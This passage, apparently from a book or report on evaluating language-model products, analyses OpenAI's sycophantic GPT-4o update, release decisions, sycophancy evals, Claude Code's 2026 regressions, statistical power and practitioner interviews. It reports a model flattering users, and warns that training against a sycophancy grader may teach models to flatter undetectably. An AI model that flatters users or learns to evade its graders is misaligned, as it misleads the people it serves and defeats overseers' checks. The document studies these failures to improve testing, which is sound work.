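Thumbs-up ratings had a further weakness because OpenAI had also used them in training. After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning, in which software scores its replies using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score highly. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as one of its outcomes. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its results in a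 test that uses such ratings.

A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up, since it usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote a question also judges the answer. Someone who has just shared a business plan is a poor judge of whether the model should have praised it. The shop could ask a second person, with no stake in the return, to check the answer against the return policy.

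In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with the shop's return fee, because customers eventually discover the truth. It may not help when people go on enjoying something that harms them. HH also did well on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than clicks.

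OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful enough to come back to. But when OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use causes harm, since lonely or distressed people may use it more, but it makes frequent use an unreliable sign of benefit. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not intend to optimise replies for "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep to that, it needs a measure that can separate beneficial time from the rest, which a count of returning users can't do.

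### Changes that do harm only together

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. The April update included changes to how the model used ratings, memory of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. Suppose the shop tries two changes to its assistant: telling it to be warmer and more agreeable, and letting it see the customer's earlier conversations. The invented figures below are the percentages of correct replies.

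| | Without earlier conversations | With earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old tone | 80 | 84 |
| Warmer tone | 83 | 71 |

The warmer tone adds 3 points alone, and the earlier conversations add 4. If the effects simply added up, both together would give 87%. Instead they give 71%, because a customer who wrongly said last week that returns are free now has an assistant that remembers the claim and is eager to agree. The interaction is the difference between the actual and expected results:

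71 − 83 − 84 + 80 = −16 points

Airbnb's engineers advise changing one variable at a time, which makes it clear what caused a result. But a team that tests each change only against the old version fills three of the four cells and misses the 71, the result for both changes together. A factorial design fills all four, and every customer helps to estimate the effect of both changes. Interactions are harder to measure because the estimate combines the noise from all four cells. The margin of error on the 16-point interaction is also about 16 points with 100 customers in each cell, and 5 points with 1,000.

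Averaged over both columns, the warmer tone lowers the score by 5 points, although it helps when the assistant can't see earlier conversations.

Reward signals used together in training can easily interact. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 1.2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.8, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.4. These numbers are invented, but the example matches OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

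Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten changes make 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions. It takes fewer tests to try the full combination first and, if it does badly, remove one change at a time, which adds at most ten more versions.

A factorial design alone would not have caught the problem with the April release. OpenAI tested the combined model offline and in an A/B test, and it scored well because none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also has not published results for the separate changes that would confirm its explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from staff who examined what went into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

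### Should expert unease stop a release?

OpenAI released the update on the basis of good test results, despite the misgivings of a few experienced testers, and afterwards called this "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a release if proxy measurements or qualitative signals indicate behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

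Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evals and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that models often seem odd, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He also quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

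However, experts also raise false alarms, and few people hear about them because nobody publishes an account when testers dislike a model that turns out fine. To judge how reliable its testers are, OpenAI would need to count all their warnings, including those about releases that went well, and it has published no such count.

Even good testers can be wrong most of the time when they object. Suppose 50 of 1,000 releases are bad, and testers object to 40 of those and to 190 of the 950 good ones. Then 40 of their 230 objections, or 17%, are right. Blocking every release they object to is still worthwhile if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. That might not be true of a small change to the shop's prompt. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and delaying the update for a week would have done them little harm.

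The A/B result should also have reassured OpenAI less than it did. Users would probably like a flattering model in a short test, so their approval was not evidence against the testers' specific complaint.

When testers are uneasy about a change, a team can test for what worries them instead of ignoring them or giving them a veto. If the head of customer support feels that a new prompt agrees with customers too much, the shop could write 50 questions containing a false claim, such as "Returns are free, aren't they?", and run both prompts on them. Suppose the model accepts the false claim on 4 questions with the old prompt and on 15 with the new one, with 12 new failures and 1 fixed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.003, and the shop has good reason to hold the release. If the two prompts do equally well, she may have noticed a harmless change of style, or a fault that these questions don't cover.

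OpenAI could have tested HH in a similar way by presenting the same weak business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then comparing the replies. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### The sycophancy tests OpenAI has published since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evals to its release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reported the first results. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better, on a fixed set of conversations designed to resemble real use and elicit bad replies. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

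The online result is more convincing because it comes from a random sample of replies to real users. But OpenAI gives only the relative fall, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy still was. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the scoring methods used in training and testing overlap, the model may have learned to avoid whatever the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against sycophancy may eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing.

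Later tests cover related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. A model can encourage someone to depend on it without flattering them, so this test can't replace one for sycophancy. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested compliance with the whole Model Spec on 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied on 72%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and the later GPT-5.3 Instant on 84%. The prompts cover 225 points, with an average of fewer than three prompts each, and the post gives no separate figure for sycophancy. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it also runs targeted assessments of sycophancy.

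An average can hide high rates of sycophancy on particular topics. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to find such problems before users do. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count unwanted behaviour in the new replies, and after release OpenAI compares the predicted rates with those in real use. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common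 in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change, and it underestimated the rate of one kind of cheating by a factor of 21.

Such a simulation could have shown HH flattering people in ordinary conversations if someone had looked for it. But it generates only one new reply per conversation, so it would not show a user and a model encouraging each other over many turns.

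OpenAI has since had conflicting test results for another model. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, has no section on sycophancy but includes long simulated conversations with users in distress. In those about self-harm, the share of replies that met OpenAI's policy fell significantly (in the statistical sense), from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

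This time OpenAI had measured the relevant behaviour with real users and disclosed the warning. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and outsiders don't know how many the online experiments included. They therefore can't tell whether the new model was as safe as the old one or the experiments were too small to show the difference.

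## Claude Code in spring 2026: three regressions the tests did not stop

A year after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Anthropic reversed three changes to Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the decline to the three changes, all in the software around its models. Developers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

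| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic saw the loss but gave it too little weight |
| Bug that kept deleting old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | The tests missed the condition that triggered it |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | The tests were too narrow or too insensitive |

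### Lower reasoning effort: a loss that the tests showed

Claude Code sends the model an effort setting, which affects how long the model reasons before acting. In February, Anthropic set the default for Opus 4.6 to high. Some users found that the model then thought so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March.

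The tests worked here, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* blames them for missing all three problems. The mistake was in deciding how much quality to give up for speed.

Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, defended the decision on the forum Hacker News. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and pointed out that a dialog had announced the change and let people opt out. One user replied that they had learned of the new default only when quality "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day of work.

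An eval can measure speed and failures, but how much harm a failure does depends on the user's work. Suppose medium effort saves two minutes per task but causes three more failures in every 100 tasks. Over those 100 tasks, a developer who needs 90 minutes to repair each failure saves 200 minutes and loses 270, while one who needs ten minutes per repair loses only 30.

Most users kept medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. This is weak evidence that they liked it, because people often leave defaults alone. The complaints came only from people who minded enough to write. Anthropic could have learned more by A/B testing the two defaults and counting how often users discarded or redid Claude's work. It restored the high default on 7 April and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

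Medium effort also saves Anthropic computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, though it attributes the decline to specific technical causes and denies degrading its models on purpose. Any team that pays for every token has a reason to overrate a cheaper setting. The team can guard against this by writing down, before it sees the results, how much quality it would give up for a given saving.

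### The caching bug: a condition that the tests missed

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see later why it made each edit. Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid reprocessing a long conversation at every turn, and removes it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that must wait while the model reprocesses the whole conversation, which also uses part of the user's allowance. InfoQ reports that Cherny's extreme example was a conversation of 900,000 tokens.

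On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to shorten these conversations. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software would delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

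The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic calls the trigger a corner case, but it was routine for Willison (2026), who commented on Anthropic's account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

The appliance shop would have the same gap if its test conversations all ran without a break but many customers asked a question in the evening and came back the next morning. The harness can test this without an overnight wait by changing the time the software reads from the clock, continuing the conversation, and checking that the assistant can still identify the blender the customer bought.

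### The length limit: a drop that appeared only in broader tests

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says helps the model with hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task required more, final responses to 100 words. In several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic found no regressions on the evals it ran, and it released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

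While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on individual lines of the prompt using a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

The original evals may have lacked the kind of task that the limit affected, had too few cases, or been too easy. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model three times at each of three effort levels on two small tests, one of code repair and one of maths and counting. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code repair test. Saxton rightly concludes that the tests were too easy to show where extra effort helps.

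### How many cases it takes to see a three-point drop

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 5%. If two versions have true pass rates p₁ and p₂, and each answers its own random sample of questions, the number of cases needed per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

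The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The team needs about 2,900 cases per version to detect a fall from 80% to 77%.

A paired test needs fewer. If D is the share of questions on which the two versions' verdicts differ, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

With D at 10%, the team needs roughly 870 cases. The new version would break 6.5% of them and fix 3.5%. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many, or about 3,500.

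These figures are only illustrative. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evals or their starting scores, or say whether the 3% fall is in percentage points. If the fall is relative, a score of 80% would drop to 77.6%, and the paired test would need about 1,360 cases.

With only 200 paired cases, the same three-point drop would be statistically significant about one time in four. About one time in ten, the new version would score at least as well as the old one. A team that blocks a release only when the drop is significant would therefore miss most losses of this size, and several small losses could add up to a large one.

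The shop could instead decide to tolerate a loss of at most three points, and release a change only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above −3. If the two versions scored the same on 200 cases, the interval would run from about −4.4 to +4.4, so the team would have to collect more cases. With 870 cases, it would run from −2.1 to +2.1, and the team could release the change.

Choosing the right cases can be more efficient than adding cases at random. Suppose a fault like the caching bug affects the 20% of sessions that go idle and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls from 80% to 76%, and an unpaired test on a representative mix of sessions would need about 1,700 cases per version to detect that. A test of only idle sessions would need about 80 per version, while a test with no idle sessions would miss the fault however many cases it included.

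### What a drop on one eval is worth

Anthropic does not say how many evals or prompt lines its ablations covered, so readers can't tell how many false alarms to expect. If it had tested 20 lines on ten evals and none of the lines had any effect, about five of the 200 comparisons (2.5%) would still have shown a significant drop by chance.

The result on two models is stronger evidence. If their scores varied independently, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of the 200 comparisons showed a false drop on both. The real chance is probably higher, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are closely related and presumably answered the same questions. But Anthropic had reason to suspect this line, because it believes writing at length helps Opus 4.7 with hard problems. Repeating the ablation on new cases would have shown whether the drop was real.

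Anthropic could withdraw the line with less certainty than that. Removing it would give users longer replies and use more tokens, but keeping it risked worse code. A team can reasonably require less evidence to undo a change than to make one.

### Removing prompt lines in practice

Anthropic writes that the length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line from the complete prompt measures that line's effect alongside all the others, which is what matters to users. But this test can miss lines that have the same effect. If the shop's prompt contains both "be brief" and "use no more than 80 words", removing either may leave the replies just as short. The team might conclude that neither line matters, although together they make the assistant leave out the return fee.

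A Reddit user reported that Claude Code's prompt still asked for brevity after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit. The user added reminders to counter five suspected faults and found that the output improved. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak, since one person changed several things at once without a controlled comparison. The user's report doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic either, because the phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", is not in the line that Anthropic withdrew.

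Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that by July the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) describes the routine Cherny recommends for each new model. The team deletes the whole prompt, uses the product for real work and notes where the model makes mistakes. It restores a line only if the model keeps making the mistake the line was meant to prevent.

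This routine works better for overlapping lines because it removes them all at once. It also removes corrections for habits the new model no longer has. Vonk, who had never removed a line from his own 5,100 words of instructions, reports that the model became slightly smarter after Anthropic's cut.

Ordinary use is a poor way to notice small losses, though. An engineer who tries 50 tasks will see about ten failures at a success rate of 80% and 11 or 12 at 77%, a difference nobody will notice. Rare but serious failures may not appear at all. If the shop deleted its rule about passing injured customers to a colleague, the mistake might go unnoticed for months, until another customer reported a kettle burn. The shop should run its tests for such cases on the shortened prompt before any customer uses it.

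### Why the causes were hard to find

The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for nearly two weeks. After Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the bug still made the assistant forgetful for three more days when people returned to old sessions. A team tracking only total complaints could have concluded that the lower effort setting had caused none of them. Anthropic then introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could easily blame the new model for problems the limit caused.

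Outside measurements did not distinguish between these explanations. Nolan cites tests by Veracode, a security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference is little evidence of a decline, and comparing two models can't show the effect of changes to Claude Code.

Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the company's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

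Some users had better evidence than Anthropic's tests provided. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*, she argued that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February. She also found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first.

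Cherny replied that part of this came from how sessions were recorded. A February update had stopped the software from showing the model's reasoning, so stored sessions would contain less reasoning than had taken place. He added that since 9 February Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning, which was a real change. Missing reasoning in the logs cannot explain the shift in tool calls, which the logs still recorded. But Laurenzo had no control group, and different work in March could also have changed how Claude used its tools. A team that changes what its traces record should note the date, so that nobody later mistakes the new logging for a change in the model's behaviour.

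### The infrastructure faults of 2025

Anthropic had been through something similar the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
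- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made unlikely tokens very likely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A third fault could make the software overlook the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

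About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to the log in its *Model output quality* (2025).

As in 2026, the first complaints seemed to reflect normal variation, overlapping faults produced contradictory reports, and other software masked one of the bugs. Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It also said that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault may leave the final score unchanged. An agent that writes a stray character, sees the program fail and removes the character still passes the test. A harness that also counted failed tool calls and repeated attempts might have revealed the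 extra work.

One of Anthropic's remedies was a test for unexpected characters. Checks for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than an overall score. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English reply in 1,000, code that looks for them has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 replies. If the same fault lowered the pass rate from 80% to 79.9%, an unpaired comparison would need about 2.5 million cases per version to detect the drop.

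Anthropic also promised more sensitive evals and continuous quality tests on its live systems. Seven months later, its evals again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code, not in the systems that served the models, so this doesn't prove that the earlier remedies failed. Tests that sent questions directly to a model would have found nothing wrong. A team has to test the complete product, including the settings, saved conversations and prompt its users have.

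### Gradual release and what has changed since

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the prompt line by line. It said that instructions written for one model would apply only to that model, and that more staff would use the same version as customers. Any change that might trade quality for something else would go through a waiting period, more evals and a gradual release.

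In a gradual release, a company limits the harm from a fault by giving a change to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and widening it in steps if nothing goes wrong. If the company picks the users at random, and separately for each change, it also has a factorial design and can separate the effects of overlapping changes. The wait between steps matters too, because a fault that appears after an idle hour won't show up in the first few minutes.

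Gradual release works only if someone measures the right outcome. Anthropic was already trying changes on small groups in 2025, and the three faults still got through. The routing fault started small and grew because of another change more than three weeks later, so monitoring has to continue after everyone has the new version.

Complaints are more useful when the team can sort them by condition. Suppose the shop normally gets 280 complaints a week, 28 of them from customers who return to an old conversation. If a bug doubles the complaints from that group, the total rises to 308, which is within normal weekly variation. But complaints from returning customers rise from 28 to 56, which would almost never happen by chance. To see this, the shop has to record which version the customer had and whether the conversation had been idle with each complaint.

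Anthropic also plans to improve its automated code review. It reran the review on the code that had caused the caching bug, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it comes from a single known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised.

Anthropic has since published little that shows how many regressions the new checks have stopped. By October, Claude wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and one reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. These details show that Anthropic reviews a great deal of code, but to judge whether the remedies work, outsiders would need to know how many faults reached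 users before and after April, and how long each one lasted.

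## Nineteen practitioners: how product teams evaluate in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI employ large research teams, and Husain chose his cases from his clients, so these cases may not be typical. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary picture, based on interviews with 19 people who work on products built on language models. Most of them use a supplier's model through an API, as the appliance shop does. Their products included a tool that writes up clinical conversations, voice assistants for cars, a search tool for legal documents and a creative writing assistant. Some worked in companies of fewer than five people, and others at Fortune 500 firms.

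The first author held the interviews over Zoom between February and May 2025. Each lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how people evaluate their products, what obstacles they face, and how their organisation affects the work. Two of the researchers labelled three transcripts independently, compared their labels, agreed on a shared list and divided up the remaining transcripts. This process is much like error analysis, but with interviews instead of traces.

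The participants described four main ways of evaluating a product:

- User feedback, from 17 participants. Many doubted the value of thumbs-up buttons. One who works on legal research said that a thumbs-down can't show which of many possible mistakes the tool made.
- Expert review, from 15. Lawyers checked legal accuracy, for example, and interior designers scored a retailer's assistant.
- Automated tests, from 13. Only three participants actively used LLM judges.
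- Informal "vibe checks", from 12. People tried the product and judged the replies by feel.

Teams sometimes learned more from watching users than from ratings. A participant who works on voice assistants described sessions in which the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the users were delighted and felt the assistant had done exactly what they wanted.

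These counts can't show how common each method is. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which favours people who already care about evaluation. Participants described their own work, so some may use expert review without having mentioned it. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, three users of LLM judges would be compatible with a true share of 6% to 38%. Interviews are better at revealing what kinds of difficulty people have, and most of these participants had the same difficulty.

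### Knowing that a reply is bad but not what to change

Seventeen of the 19 had evaluation results that they struggled to turn into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

Sometimes the result was too vague to act on. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this themselves. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its replies.

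A precise result can also have many possible causes. One participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another said a fault may come from a combination of six things, such as the search, the ranking of passages and the model, and that finding the cause takes a separate set of tests.

Another team measured groundedness, the degree to which the customer's documents support an answer, but had never decided what any score should lead to. When a participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that it would "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product, and finding the cause of a low score would not have settled that.

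The gap therefore covers two problems with different remedies. A team that doesn't know the cause can test a suspected one, as the shop did by giving its model hand-picked passages. A team that doesn't know what to do with a score needs to agree on a release condition before measuring anything.

Earlier research had described parts of the gap that Van der Maden and colleagues present as a new finding. Their own literature review cites a 2019 study in which the tangled components of machine-learning systems made failures hard to trace. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft engineer said their team didn't know what was going wrong or how to fix it, and had no data scientist to explain it.

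The difficulty hasn't gone away with better models. In spring 2026, Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents (*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026). Eighteen had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was good. One got different scores from two runs of the same version and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the software around the model. Repeated runs and paired tests can help, but they are expensive for coding agents.

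### Remedies from the more successful teams

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three habits, drawn from what worked for their participants and from earlier research.

Their first recommendation is to plan the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could adjust. The shop might write that its search could return the warranty page instead of the return policy, that the team would see this in the trace, and that it could then change how the software splits documents into passages. One participant used a more formal method from safety engineering. His team lists what must not happen, turns the list into requirements, and links every test to a requirement, so the team can tell from a failed test which requirement the product has broken.

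The researchers also suggest that teams record what they learn in a shared log, meet for half an hour each week to update the criteria, and have experts explain why an output is wrong instead of only marking it wrong. One team reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation materials.

Finally, like Airbnb's engineers, the researchers advise changing one thing at a time, although this can miss interactions between changes, like the one OpenAI suspects in GPT-4o. They also recommend recording the date of each change, its effect and whether the team kept it.

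These habits are sensible, but nobody has tested their effects. The researchers did not compare teams that adopted them with teams that didn't, and they have no data to support their promise that a team's tenth project will take "a fraction" of the evaluation effort its first did.

The successful teams had difficulties too. The participant whose team saved weeks also asked how to use evaluation results in decisions, and said the team's process was far from formalised. Another, whose log of prompts the researchers recommend, sometimes found it easier to start again than to work out what was wrong. Good habits may have helped both teams, but they hadn't solved these problems.

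### How many teams run evals

In an earlier study, Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 others who had worked on code repositories that used language models. Only 332 replied, and 182 of those answered the questions about language models. About 77% reported that testing took manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote this as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

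About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried LLM judges, 37% had tried A/B tests, and 30% had tried running offline tests automatically on a schedule. The paper calls these shares "adopted", but they include people who tried a method and didn't find it useful.

Two surveys from late 2025 cover many companies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey and 20 detailed case studies to examine agents that already had real users. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 1,340 responses from November and December. LangChain sells software for tracing and evaluating agents, so its respondents probably include many customers and others who already take evals seriously.

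| | Who answered | Human checks | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, published 2024 | 182 people at Microsoft | 77% (manual effort) | 51% (had tried them) |
| van der Maden and colleagues, early 2025 | 19 interviewees | 15 of 19 (expert review) | 3 of 19 |
| Pan and colleagues, mid to late 2025 | 31 people with deployed agents | 74% | 52% |
| LangChain, late 2025 | Respondents whose organisations run evals | 60% | 53% |

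Fewer people used LLM judges in the interviews than in the other sources. Growth over time can't explain the difference, since the Microsoft figure is the oldest. Microsoft gives its teams tools for building LLM judges, and most of the interviewees' companies probably lacked such tools. How people were asked also matters, because they are more likely to tick a method on a list than to mention it in conversation.

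Pan and colleagues' percentages are imprecise because only 31 people answered that question. With a random sample of that size, a result of 52% would be compatible with a true share from 35% to 68%. They also overstate their result when they write in the abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% who used human evaluation may include some who relied more on another method.

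LangChain asked more directly about testing. About 52% of its respondents' organisations ran offline tests on a test set, 37% evaluated live traffic, and 29.5% did neither. Among those with agents in use, 23% had no evals. Since 89% of organisations had some way of observing what their agents did, many have records they could use for error analysis but no test set for checking whether a fix worked.

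The case studies suggest that test sets are rarer still. Of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams, 15 had no collection of tasks with known answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where building a test set took months of collecting and labelling. A company that makes voice agents had to adapt its product to each client's tools and local speech, so one test set would not suit every client. Feedback on insurance agents came late, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

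Lyu and colleagues, who have the most recent evidence, conclude that teams building coding agents are moving towards evaluation-driven development. One interviewee's company built its own tests for "almost every feature". However, 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the researchers say that not every team had adopted the full process. They also surveyed 80 other builders, most of whom agreed with their account, but that agreement doesn't show how many teams write evals before they build.

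### Is a vibe check a kind of measurement?

One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study called vibe checks "irreplaceable". The researchers agree, and describe informal judgement as a necessary adaptation to language models, not a failure of method. They note that earlier studies also found people relying on manual inspection, and give four reasons to expect this to continue: a general-purpose model has to work in a specific setting, replies vary, people disagree about what is correct, and familiar metrics often don't match what users experience.

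Yan's essay, by contrast, treats casual vibe checks as the opposite of measurement.

The fact that teams still use vibe checks is weak evidence that they need them. Teams might use them because they are quick, or because nobody has time to build anything better, and interviews can't separate these explanations. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds influenced their decision to call the difficulties fundamental. But some informal judgement seems unavoidable, because somebody has to notice that a reply is patronising before anyone can write a test for it.

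Much of the disagreement disappears when you look at what the participants did with their impressions. One participant started with a few prompts to learn what to look for, then generated more samples with different models and settings and asked users to rate them. The designer of the creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each reply sounded like a real person, and scored it out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. She called this "based on vibes", but it is an eval with a person as the grader, because it has repeated inputs, recorded outputs and a score. Her standards could still drift as she read more replies.

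When a developer tries three questions and announces that the new prompt "feels better", nobody can rerun the comparison, count the replies that got worse, or check whether the developer would reach the same verdict without knowing which prompt was new. Vibe checks are therefore a poor way to choose between two similar versions. They are still a good way to find problems, and an expert's unease about a release is a good reason to look further.

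*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) proposes making the practice more systematic by separating what people choose to test from how they judge the replies. The shop could do this with little effort. If the head of customer support always tests with a rude customer's message and a vague question, and dislikes replies that apologise twice, the team can save those messages and add her objection to the criteria.

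### The argument over Claude Code

In 2025 the dispute moved to coding products that had supposedly succeeded without evals. A speaker in a podcast excerpt, *The truth about Claude Code's evals* (2025), summed up the mood on X as "We're Claude code and we don't do evals". The reply, based on guesses about another company's work, was that Claude Code's developers probably monitored how people used it, used it themselves and analysed its errors quite systematically, and that "All of this is evals."

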